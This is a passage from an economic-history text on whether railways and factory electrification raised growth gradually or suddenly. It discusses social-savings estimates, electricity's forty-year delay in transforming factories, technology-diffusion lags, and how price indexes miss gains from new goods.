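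Leunig estimates that for all classes together, cheaper travel was worth 2.6% of GDP in 1865 and saved time another 2.4%. By 1912 the total had reached 14%, about 10 points of it from saved time. It rose partly because trains became faster, but mainly because after 1870 the companies began to carry large numbers of poorer passengers, who gained the most time.

The 14% figure overstates the benefit, as social savings estimates do when costs fall a lot. Without railways, third-class passengers would have had to walk for billions of extra hours to make the same journeys, and many would have stayed at home instead. Allowing for this, Leunig reduces the gain to about 3% of GDP in 1865 and 6% in 1912, which is still large for passenger travel alone.

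### Railways in the growth accounts

Crafts estimated how much railways added to British growth in output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| | 1830–1850 | 1850–1870 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More railway capital per worker | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| TFP growth in railways | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Railway output as a share of GDP | 1.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

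At first, nearly all of the railways' contribution came from the amount of capital invested in them. Their own productivity mattered more after 1850, when it was growing faster and the industry was four times as large relative to the economy. Their total contribution peaked 20 to 40 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, whereas the contribution of stationary steam engines was still rising a century after Watt's engine.

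The fall after 1870 occurred partly because passengers saved mostly their own time, which GDP does not count. In Leunig's estimates, the value of saved time rose from 2.4% of GDP in 1865 to about 10% in 1912, an average of roughly 0.16 percentage points a year. Counting it as output would more than triple the railways' contribution for 1870–1910, although this figure too includes journeys that nobody would have made on foot.

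### What the social saving leaves out

Fogel knowingly ignored the effect of price on demand because he wanted an upper limit on the saving from railways. If even that limit was low, railways could not have been indispensable. If demand falls by 1% for every 1% rise in price, his estimate of the saving on farm products shrinks by 28% and Fishlow's estimate of the saving on freight by 48%.

Other omissions could push the true figure above the ceiling. Paul David pointed out in 1969 that cheap transport lets firms sell to more customers, and that larger firms may have lower costs. He thought the full benefit could be ten times the social saving, but he did not name any industries where this had happened. Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears as an example. Its 1897 catalogue had 786 pages and perhaps 40,000 products, and it needed fast, reliable delivery across the country, which canals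 could not provide.

Spillovers from firms clustering together are another omission, but Crafts and Abay Mulatu found that in Britain they were still small in 1911.

It is also hard to know what canals would have cost in an America without railways. Fogel used costs from 1890, long after people had stopped trying to improve canals. With much more traffic, canals might have become congested and expensive, or engineers might have built larger and cheaper ones. Boat owners might also have raised their prices without competition from trains. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that this would have made the loss to farming 22% larger.

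### Measuring railways by the price of land

Donaldson and Hornbeck replaced Fogel's 40-mile limit with a measure called market access. A county has good market access if it can trade cheaply with many people:

market access of county o = Σ L_d / (τ_od)^θ

L_d is the population of another county d, τ_od is the cost of trading with it, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. The sum covers all other counties. The measure changes when a new line opens far away, so it captures effects on counties that the line never reaches.

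Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated the cheapest route between every pair of counties and compared changes in market access with changes in the value of farmland between 1870 and 1890. Because land can't move, farmers will pay more for it when getting crops to market becomes cheaper. In the version they published in 2016, they estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, an annual loss equal to 3.2% of GNP.

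This is only a little above Fogel's 2.7%, but their method could not have produced a much larger number, because losing every acre of American farmland would have cost only 5.35% of GNP. They also found the canals Fogel proposed much less useful than he had. In their 2013 draft, the canals made up for only 13% of the loss from removing the railways. Most farms were much closer to a railway than they would have been to a canal.

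The 3.2% also depends on the model's assumption that workers' living standards stay constant while the population adjusts. Under that assumption, the United States would have had 58% fewer people in 1890 without railways. The loss looks small partly because, in the model, the missing people would have lived just as well somewhere else.

### Why misallocation makes the loss larger

Fogel assumed, as did Donaldson and Hornbeck, that firms expand until an extra dollar of inputs produces only a dollar's worth of extra goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that American manufacturers had stopped well short of this. In census records for 1860–1880, manufacturers in the average county spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of sales. Some firms may have been unable to borrow, and others may have limited output to keep prices high.

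Suppose a workshop turns inputs worth $100 into a batch of goods worth $125, and makes 100 batches a year. A railway then saves $3 in freight costs on each batch, and the workshop expands to 120 batches. The social saving is $3 × 120, or $360. But the 20 extra batches are worth $2,500 and use inputs worth only $2,000, adding a gain of $500 that the social saving leaves out. This gain arises because the economy had been making too little of these goods, not because the workshop became more efficient.

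The size of this extra gain depends on where the new inputs come from. If they come from another workshop that also turned $100 into $125, that workshop makes 20 fewer batches and the $500 gain disappears. The gain remains if the inputs come from somewhere with a smaller gap between value and cost, or if new workers arrive from abroad.

For this reason, Hornbeck and Rotemberg's answer depends heavily on population. They estimate that without railways, but with the same population, the United States would have lost 5.5% of GDP in 1890 through this channel. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for transport costs brings the total to about 8%. If enough people had instead stayed away to keep the remaining workers as well off as they were with railways, the population would have been 66% smaller and the loss through this channel would have been 26.7% of GDP. With a population one-third smaller, roughly what remains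 without immigrants and their children, the loss is 14%.

The highest estimate probably overstates what railways were worth to the world. Many of the missing workers would have been in Europe, and if European firms had similar gaps, those workers would have produced some of the same extra gain there. The estimate also assumes that farms and services had gaps as large as those in manufacturing. With no gaps outside manufacturing, the loss falls from 26.7% to 16.5%.

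The 8% is probably too low. In the same scenario, people crowd onto land near water and real wages fall by about a third. Even if wages made up only half of national income, the lost wages would equal about 16% of that income, so the total loss could be 8% only if landowners and others gained a good deal.

Fogel's 4.7% is therefore no longer a reliable upper limit, though nobody has established a single figure to replace it. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also agree with the land-value study about canals. In their high estimate, Fogel's proposed canals would have made up for only 12% of the loss.

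### Dispensable or gradual?

A small social saving is weak evidence for gradualism, because it mostly shows that a good substitute existed. Railways replaced boats as the main carriers of American freight within about forty years, which is fast for such an expensive technology. They added little between Chicago and New York because boats already served that route well. But for a farmer fifty miles from the nearest river, the cost of reaching a market fell sharply as soon as a line opened nearby.

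Countries with few canals seem to have gained much more from railways. Leunig reports social savings of around 20–40% of national income for Mexico in 1910 and Brazil in 1913, though these figures come from different scholars who made different assumptions. Poor alternatives to rail did not guarantee a large saving. The estimate for China in 1933 is only 0.5%, possibly because the country had built too few lines.

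A large total effect can also build up gradually. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that American productivity in 1890 would have been 22.3% lower with only the railways of 1850, 15.6% lower with those of 1860, 9.9% lower with those of 1870 and 2.6% lower with those of 1880. Even the 22.3% estimate implies that the lines built after 1850 added an average of only a little over half a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

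## Why did electricity take forty years to transform factories?

The American manufacturers who first bought electric motors gained much less from them than farmers gained from a new railway, which cut their costs as soon as it opened nearby. Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but manufacturing productivity grew slowly until after the First World War. In the 1920s it grew faster than in any earlier decade on record.

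### From line shafts to one motor per machine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) reconstructed the change from contemporary accounts by engineers and managers. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the power from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke, the whole factory could stop. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

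Manufacturers replaced this system in three stages:

1. *Electric line shaft drive.* A large motor took the place of the steam engine, and the shafts and belts stayed. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way.
2. *Group drive.* Several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a department could stop or work overtime on its own. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 such motors by 1892.
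3. *Unit drive.* Each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

The stages overlapped for decades. A few manufacturers tried unit drive before 1900, but a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for some factories in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its electric line shafts until 1962. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used, but Devine infers that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War, partly because engineers were still debating its merits and few machines had suitable designs before then.

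### Why cheaper power mattered so little

Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20–25%. But fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost. Unit drive saved more energy but often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's maximum demand, while a shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group.

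Owners made larger gains by redesigning their factories once the shafts had gone. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, which cut the time workers spent moving materials. Overhead cranes could travel through space that belts had filled, and workers could take portable tools to a heavy piece instead of moving the piece. Roofs no longer had to hold up tons of shafting, so buildings could be lighter and have skylights. Owners could also spread production over a single storey, because they no longer needed to stack floors around a central engine.

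In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A gain of 20–30% cuts labour and capital costs per unit by 17–23%, many times the saving on fuel. The reports probably overstate the gain, because they came from enthusiasts and early successes, and Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors. But even a quarter of that gain would have been worth more than the fuel saving.

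Buying motors was therefore only part of the investment. Owners also had to redesign their buildings and the way work moved through them, and toolmakers had to redesign the machines. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive.

### When is it worth scrapping a working factory?

Many owners already had factories that worked. The economist W. E. G. Salter explained why a sensible owner may keep old equipment long after something better is available. The money spent on the old equipment is gone whatever the owner does, so the owner should keep the equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running new equipment.

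Suppose a steam-driven factory spends $90 on wages, materials and fuel for each batch of goods. A new electric factory would spend $75, but it would also have to earn $20 a batch to pay for its buildings and machines. Its full cost is therefore $95, so the owner of the steam factory should keep it. Someone with no factory would have to pay for buildings and machines either way. If those also took $20 a batch for a new steam factory, its full cost would be $110, so the newcomer should choose electricity.

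A rise in wages can change the owner's decision. Suppose wages account for $60 of the old factory's $90 running cost per batch and $45 of the new one's $75. If wages rise by half and other prices stay the same, a batch costs $120 to run in the old factory and $117.50 in the new one, including the cost of building it. The owner should now rebuild, even though the technology hasn't improved.

Devine found that, as Salter's rule predicts, electric utilities had more success with firms building new plants than with firms that already generated their own power, because few manufacturers would write off working equipment early. David and Wright also argue that most of the delay before the 1920s occurred because replacing serviceable plants was unprofitable.

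Sunk investment can't explain the whole delay, though. Devine's figures for total power and electricity's share of it let us calculate how much non-electric power American manufacturers still used to drive machinery.

| Year | Total (million horsepower) | Electric share | Electric motors | Steam, water and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | under 5% | under 0.5 | over 9.3 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 4.6 | 13.9 |
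| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 33.7 | 9.5 |

Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers added about as much steam and other non-electric power as electric power. They had not already paid for this non-electric equipment, so many of them must have thought steam was the better choice or been extending factories that already had shafts. From 1909 to 1919, nearly all the growth was in electric power, while non-electric power held steady. It did not shrink until the 1920s, when it fell by almost a third.

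Electricity became a better choice partly because it got cheaper. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. Steam turbines and regional networks then let utilities supply power more cheaply, and by 1919 utilities supplied 57% of motor capacity. According to David and Wright, the real price of utility power fell substantially only from about 1914–17. A small firm that could not afford a generator could now use motors, and a large firm no longer needed its own power station.

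### The surge of the 1920s

Electricity's effect on productivity was abrupt when it came. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Devine reproduces output and input figures that show how large the change was.

| Change over the decade | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
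|---|---|---|
| Output | +41% | +64% |
| Hours worked | +25% | −5% |
| Capital | +71% | +8% |

In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, which had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. David and Wright borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, which rises evenly across industries, and "mushroom" growth, which springs up in scattered places. The 1920s fit the yeast pattern, which suggests a cause that reached nearly every industry.

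Electricity fits that description. Its share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80% in the 1920s. But it had risen by about as much in the decade before, when productivity hardly grew, so the share alone can't explain why productivity growth sped up when it did. David and Wright argue that manufacturers had mostly added motors to old factories before 1919, whereas in the 1920s they built new ones around unit drive.

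The evidence for this is indirect, since nobody counted the factories with unit drive. Horsepower per unit of capital barely changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36% in the 1920s. Unit drive needs several times as much motor capacity, so its spread would have produced such a rise. David and Wright also found that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more, and that the relationship grew stronger during the decade.

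Other changes reached many industries at the same time. Ford's assembly methods spread quickly in the 1920s, partly because the company was open about them, and factories adopted machines for handling materials. David and Wright treat these changes as subsidiary parts of electrification because they often worked better with electric power, though they concede that automated handling did not require it. They therefore credit electricity with gains that another historian might attribute to mass production.

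### Dearer labour

David and Wright do not think that electricity was enough by itself to transform factories. Before 1914 more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The First World War stopped them, and new laws then kept most of them out. After 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before.

In the worked example above, a wage rise of more than a third is enough to make an owner rebuild. This may help explain how a gradual technology could have an abrupt effect. Higher wages and cheaper electricity reached most manufacturers within a few years of each other, when investment was high, so rebuilding could have become worthwhile for many factories at about the same time. Each factory also got much of its gain at once, because a few machines that still needed a shaft could make it hard to rearrange the rest.

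David and Wright emphasise changes in employment more than labour costs alone. Employers became choosier and tried to keep their workers longer. This policy suited electrified plants, where a careless worker could disrupt a whole line. Firms wanted people who could read, calculate and learn new routines, and American high schools were by then producing many more of them.

The 5% growth rate may overstate the lasting change. American productivity had long moved in swings of about twenty years, so growth over a single decade can reflect the upward half of a swing. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, used statistical filters to separate the trend in output per worker from these swings. They found that the trend accelerated between the wars, but only mildly compared with the swings. In David and Wright's own figures, manufacturing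 TFP growth fell to about 2% a year in 1929–37, still well above the prewar rate.

### Did other countries have the same surge?

If electricity caused the American surge, other countries should have had a similar one when their factories electrified. David and Wright looked at Britain, where manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9% in 1924–37. Capital per unit of output fell in every British industry group, much as it had in America. Growth was also faster after 1929 than in the late 1920s, which fits the fact that Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933.

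But Britain never came close to 5% a year. Wages there had also jumped between 1913 and 1924, and a national cut in working hours in 1919 raised labour costs further, so electricity and expensive labour together did not guarantee a surge. David and Wright suggest that Britain had too few suitable workers, because apprenticeship was declining and schools had not replaced it. Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency for part of the period, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of schooling.

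Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use per manufacturing worker in five countries. It followed similar paths in Britain, France, Germany and Japan, well behind the United States, but productivity in those four countries followed different paths.

| Country | Growth of manufacturing output per worker between the wars |
|---|---|
| United States | Faster trend, with an exceptional surge in the 1920s |
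| Britain | Faster trend throughout |
| Japan | Faster trend, though its timing is unclear |
| France | Fast growth in the 1920s, stagnation in the 1930s |
| Germany | No statistically significant acceleration |

They conclude that electricity brought no general productivity bonus. Their earlier paper, *Electricity Diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, however, found that productivity accelerated everywhere it covered except Germany, and that the acceleration was correlated with the spread of electricity. The papers differ mainly in interpretation, since Germany was an exception in both, but the later one added France and a test across British industries.

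That test used census data on 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so differences in the growth of electricity use account for about 5% of the variation in productivity growth. This is strong evidence against the view that productivity rises whenever electricity use does. It is weaker evidence against David, who argues that the gains come from redesigning factories, often long after the first motors arrive. Five years is a short time to look for such an effect, especially in a depression, and electricity use does not show whether a factory had changed its layout.

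The two pairs of economists also disagree about how far Britain caught up. David and Wright say that British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s. Ristuccia and Solomou find that an American worker used about three times as much electricity as a European one for most of the period. Both may be right, because electricity can supply the same share of power in two countries while one uses far more power per worker. British manufacturers paid roughly 50% more for electricity than American ones in the mid-1930s, so they had less reason to use as much.

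The comparison does not contradict David's account of American factories, but it makes the account harder to generalise. David originally wrote it to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s, a puzzle known as the Solow paradox. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he argued for taking a long view of such changes and stressed that their course depends on particular circumstances. David and Wright later estimated that computers were about as widespread in the American economy of the late 1980s as electric drive had been in factories around 1900. It was therefore too early to be disappointed, but they warned that the similarity could not show that a productivity surge would follow.

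### Learning to run a new factory

A firm may take years to learn how to use a new building and new machines well. Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, built a mathematical model to see how much delay this could cause. In their model, a plant's design fixes its basic technology when it opens, and later plants get better designs. Each plant then becomes more productive as its staff gain experience. An owner has a reason to keep an old but well-run plant, because learning would start over in a new one.

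They used modern American data on how plants grow and shrink with age to estimate how much plants learn, and found that learning continues for at least twenty years. They then simulated a permanent increase, starting in 1869, in the rate at which new designs improve. The results change completely if plants do not learn on average.

| | With learning | Without average learning |
|---|---|---|
| Years for new designs to produce half of output | 46 | 4 |
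| Years for productivity growth to rise by one percentage point | 50 | 5 |

Counting from 1869, electric motors took about fifty years to provide half of factory power, so the model with learning seems to fit well. The fit depends partly on the starting date, since electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. A better comparison is the time a technology takes to go from 5% to 50%, which was 19 years in the model and about 20 for electric motors.

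The estimate of learning is less secure. Atkeson and Kehoe assume that plants grow because they are learning, but a plant may also grow because it has found more customers. Economists who measured learning by the productivity of plants as they aged found much less of it, and when Atkeson and Kehoe put one such estimate into their model, new designs accounted for half of output after only six years. They argue that this method is flawed, because a plant that learns will hire more workers until its output per worker is no higher than elsewhere. That is true in their model but not necessarily in real factories.

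The model also makes the acceleration too smooth. It produces average productivity growth of 2.3% a year for 1899–1929, close to the actual 2.6%, but David and Wright found that growth jumped from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–29. Learning can help explain why the gains came late, but not why so many came in one decade.

Steam had replaced water power in American factories even more slowly. It began to spread between 1800 and 1810, and by 1869 it supplied only about half of factory power. Devine points out that steam required no comparable redesign, because a steam engine could turn the same shafts as a waterwheel. But a factory owner with a good waterwheel on a reliable river had little reason to start paying for coal. Electricity's long delay therefore does not by itself show that redesign was the obstacle.

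Atkeson and Kehoe's model predicts slow change only where people have built up a great deal of knowledge about the old technology, so their main conclusion is that slow change is not a general rule. For computers to have spread as slowly as electricity, over half of the workforce would have had to work in organisations whose business practices were more than sixty years old.

### Have the delays become shorter?

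*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) compares adoption delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

This lag runs from the invention to a technology's arrival in a country, so it can end long before the technology is in wide use. Records of first use are often missing, so the economists infer the date of arrival from the shape of the later growth in use. A simplified version of the equation is

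log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag. The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. If use is still rising steeply in a country, the technology probably arrived recently. A country that got the technology early but uses little of it has a lower curve, with a smaller a, that flattened long ago.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable-energy ones, in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years. It fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000.

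Part of that fall may only reflect how recent the newer technologies are. A technology invented in 2005 can't yet have a measured lag of fifty years, and countries that still haven't adopted it may be missing from the average. But the fall is probably partly real. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

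A technology can arrive in a country early and still not be used heavily. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones. This gap has widened over time for older technologies but shows signs of narrowing for those invented after 2000.

A shorter adoption lag also doesn't mean that productivity gains arrive sooner. The United States had commercial electric power almost as soon as anyone did, so its adoption lag for electricity was very short. Almost all of the forty years that its factories took to benefit came after that lag had ended.

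## Do growth statistics miss the gains from new goods?

The long delays for steam and electricity appear in statistics on output and productivity, which depend on prices. Economists calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so overstating inflation by one percentage point understates growth by one point. New goods are especially hard to price. If statisticians missed most of what people gained from the first electric lights or cars, the economy may have changed sooner than the figures show.

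### How a new good enters a price index

Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, explain how American statisticians added new products to the consumer price index at the time. When a new item replaced an old one, the statisticians recorded the prices of both in the month of the changeover and treated the whole price difference as a difference in quality. From then on they followed the new item's price.

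Suppose an oil lamp costs $10 and gives 100 hours of light, or 10 cents an hour. A new lamp costs $15 and gives 300 hours, or 5 cents an hour. Anyone who switches gets light at half the price, but the statisticians assume that the new lamp is worth 50% more than the old one, so the price index doesn't change. Over the next ten years the new lamp's price falls to $6, or 2 cents an hour. The index then falls by 60%, although light is 80% cheaper than it was with the old lamp.

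The error is larger if the new lamp enters the index late. Statisticians who wait ten years will compare a $10 lamp with a $6 one, treat the new lamp as worse, and record no fall in price. Such delays were common. The car entered the CPI in 1935, and the video recorder in 1987, about a decade after it began to sell in volume.

A completely new good has no older version to compare it with. In theory, economists usually imagine that it was already on sale at a "virtual price" so high that nobody bought it, and count its arrival as a fall from that price to the actual one. The economist Jerry Hausman tried this with Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal, and put the virtual price at about twice the shop price. If other new cereals were similar, the CPI for cereal could have been as much as 25% too high. Bresnahan and Gordon mention the objection that a new cereal mainly replaces other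 cereals. The virtual price also depends on a guess about how people would behave at prices that no shop ever charged.

### Two centuries of light

William Nordhaus, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, avoided these problems by pricing light itself instead of lamps and fuel. Light can be measured in lumens whether it comes from a candle or a bulb. He tested some old technologies to find out how much light they gave. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood and measured the glow with a light meter, then repeated the measurement with a Roman lamp full of sesame oil. He could then use fuel prices and wages to calculate the labour price of light, which is how long a person had to work to pay for a given amount.

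*Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, from Human Progress, reports William Nordhaus's estimates of how long people had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what a modern bulb produces in an hour. The time fell from 5.4 hours in 1800 to 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992.

Conventional price indexes missed nearly all of the gains from cheaper light. The nominal price of light in 1992 was about one three-hundredth of its 1800 level. Nordhaus found that conventional indexes had overstated the growth in this price by a factor of 900 to 1,600, so they must have shown it rising three- to fivefold. Over 192 years, the error averages 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points a year.

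The price of light fell fairly gradually. By the BBC's figures, a 60-hour working week paid for ten days of continuous bright light in 1900, over five months in 1920 and ten years in 1990. That is a gain of about fifteenfold in the twenty years when tungsten filaments replaced carbon ones, and about 24-fold in the next seventy. Compact fluorescent bulbs brought another fivefold gain in the early 1990s. Most of the improvement came after Edison's first bulbs, which date from around 1880.

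### Is light typical?

Nordhaus also made a rough estimate for the whole economy. He sorted consumer goods into three groups, from those that had hardly changed, such as food eaten at home, to those that technology had transformed, such as transport and medical care. He then guessed the error for each group. Official figures show American real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. The rise becomes 40-fold when corrected using his low estimate of the error and 190-fold using his high one, which implies that official figures missed about 0.6 or 1.4 percentage points of growth a year.

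The economist Charles Hulten tested these estimates by projecting them backwards, as Mokyr did with British incomes. Average disposable income in the United States was about $17,200 in 1991. Dividing this by the growth since 1800 gives an average income in 1800, in 1991 dollars, of $1,300 on the official figures, $430 on Nordhaus's low estimate and $90 on his high one. The $90 figure can't be right, because it comes to 25 cents a day, and the food an average American ate in 1800 would have cost more than that in 1991. Light is therefore an extreme case, and the true error for all goods is probably nearer to Nordhaus's low estimate or below it.

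People also value extra light less once they have plenty of it. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, light in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, and each person used 6,500 times as much. The benefit people got from light did not rise nearly as much as their use of it. Spending on light per head roughly doubled while GDP per head rose 15-fold, so light took up a much smaller share of people's budgets.

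Bresnahan and Gordon suggest a thought experiment in which people choose between spending $1,000 from the 1893 Sears catalogue, at 1893 prices, and spending it from the 1993 one. In official indexes, 1993 prices are more than ten times their 1893 level, but Bresnahan and Gordon expect that most people would put the rise at three, five or seven times, because the later catalogue has goods that nobody in 1893 could buy. They add that modern people may overvalue some of these goods. A suburban family can hardly manage without a car, but their great-grandparents lived within walking distance of the shops and didn't need one.

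### Official attempts to correct the error

The United States Senate appointed a commission under the economist Michael Boskin to estimate how far the CPI was overstating inflation. Its report, *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), put the error at 1.1 percentage points a year from then on, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6, and at about 1.3 points a year for the years just before. Only part of this came from new goods and better quality. The rest had other causes, such as shoppers switching to cheaper goods and discount stores. GAO's *Consumer Price Index* reports that a few years later, after some corrections to the index, former members of the commission put the remaining error at 0.73 to 0.9 points, mostly from new products and quality.

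Not everybody agreed that the statistics understated growth. An article in The New York Review of Books reported that statisticians already made large adjustments for quality, and that some economists thought these were too generous.

American statisticians adopted hedonic prices for computers. They estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed or memory, and then calculate what a machine with fixed characteristics would cost each year. British statisticians kept to traditional methods. Crafts reports that official computer prices fell 7.3 percentage points a year faster in the United States than in Britain in 1979–89, and 8.8 points faster in 1989–94. Since buyers in both countries could get much the same machines, most of that gap probably came from the difference in statistical methods.

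Even hedonic prices, which adjust for features such as speed and memory, can miss part of the gain from a new good. If a new computer can do a job that no earlier one could do at any price, it is worth more to the buyer than its speed and memory alone would suggest. Shane Greenstein estimated that such new capabilities provided as much as half of what computer buyers gained in the 1970s.

### Growth missed when one firm replaces another

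Statisticians have a further problem when a product disappears because a rival has made a better one. They usually assume that its price would have changed at the same rate as the prices of products that survived. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, show with an example how this loses growth. Suppose that

- 80% of products don't improve, and their prices rise by 4%;
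- 10% improve in the hands of their existing makers, and their quality-adjusted prices fall by 6%;
- 10% give way to better products from rivals, and those quality-adjusted prices also fall by 6%.

True inflation is 2%, but statisticians who leave out the last group and average the rest get 2.9%. If total spending grows by 4%, they report growth of 1.1% instead of the true 2%.

To estimate the loss for the real economy, Aghion and colleagues looked at market shares. When new producers take business from old ones, they are presumably offering better value. The formula is

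missing growth = ln(S₀ / S₁) / (σ − 1)

S₀ and S₁ are the shares of the market held by surviving producers before and after the change, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. If the survivors' share falls from 97% to 96% in a year and σ is 3, missing growth is about 0.5%. Missing growth is smaller when σ is higher, because a slight advantage is then enough to win many customers.

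They applied this to American businesses outside farming, using each plant's employment as a stand-in for its sales.

| | Measured TFP growth (% a year) | Missing growth | Corrected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1995 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| 2006–2013 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.63 |

The size of the missing growth is uncertain. It averages 0.54 percentage points a year in the main estimate, 0.43 if σ − 1 is a quarter higher and 0.72 if it is a quarter lower. The method also assumes that new products come only from new plants, which is more realistic for restaurants than for factories. But the pattern over time is fairly stable. Measured growth fell by 1.7 points after 2005, and correcting for missing growth removes only about a tenth of that fall.

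Over 60% of the missing growth comes from hotels, restaurants and shops rather than from anything a historian would call a breakthrough, probably because national chains were opening new branches. Missing growth in the information sector rose sharply, from 0.22% a year in the first period to 1.90% in the last, but the sector employed so few people that this added only 0.04 points a year to the national figure.

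### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

The Solow paradox takes its name from the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts and David both answer that it was too soon to expect much from computers. Another answer is that the statistics were wrong, and mismeasured prices are only one possible source of error.

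Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a general purpose technology needs complementary investment, as firms have to train people, reorganise departments and design new procedures. Accountants treat this work as a cost, although it creates lasting value, much as building an office does.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of goods a day. It buys computers and assigns ten of the workers to redesign how everyone works. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are producing something useful. When the redesign is finished, all 100 make goods again and produce 110 units a day. Measured productivity has risen by 22% from its low point. This overstates the improvement, because the new procedures are a form of capital that the firm paid for, but the statistics don't count them as an input. Measured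 productivity growth is too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error looks like a J.

"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that American TFP was 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017, after counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. Slides by Syverson (2022) attribute only 3.7 points to hardware in 2016, after almost fifty years, which leaves roughly 12 for software. Hardware had already passed the bottom of its J-curve, so official figures had lately been overstating its contribution to growth.

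These estimates rely on firms' stock market values. The slides assume that each dollar of computer capital goes with $10 of a firm's market value, based on an earlier study that found about $12, give or take $4. On this view, the other $9 is mostly the value of hidden investment. But a firm may be worth more because it has little competition, or because good managers both buy computers and run the business well. Hidden investment would then be smaller than estimated.

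### Would better statistics make the change look sudden?

Even a large error in growth statistics need not change the date at which growth accelerates. Suppose British statistics missed half a percentage point of growth in every year from 1760 to 1860. TFP growth would then be 0.79% a year before 1800, 0.87% in 1800–1830 and 1.21% in 1830–1860, instead of 0.29%, 0.37% and 0.71%. The acceleration would come at the same date but look milder, with growth rising by about half instead of more than doubling.

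Errors in the growth statistics would support the case for sudden change only if they were much larger in the decades just after a breakthrough. For growth in 1800–1830 to match that of the next thirty years, the statistics would have to miss 0.34 percentage points a year more in the earlier period. Over thirty years, that adds up to about 10% of national output. Even errors in the price of light would explain little of this gap. If households spent 2% of their income on light, an error of 3.6 percentage points a year in its price would hide only 0.07 points of growth.

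Some evidence suggests that the errors do come early. Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg found that the quality-adjusted price of American cars, after inflation, fell by about 5% a year between 1906 and 1940. It fell fastest in the first decade, long before cars entered the CPI. But few people owned a car in 1906, so the fall made little difference to the average household. The uncounted gain from cars was probably largest in the 1910s and 1920s, thirty or forty years after the first cars. Air conditioning took even longer to spread. The basic patent dates from 1906, cinemas began to use air conditioning in 1922, and room units reached the mass market only in the early 1950s.

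Better health may be a larger omission than any consumer good, because GDP does not count longer lives. Mokyr and Rebecca Stein attribute much of the great fall in deaths in the forty years before the First World War to the germ theory of disease. The idea was new and the benefit huge, but very little of it appeared in the output statistics. This benefit also arrived slowly, because doctors took years to accept the theory and households took longer to change how they washed and cooked.

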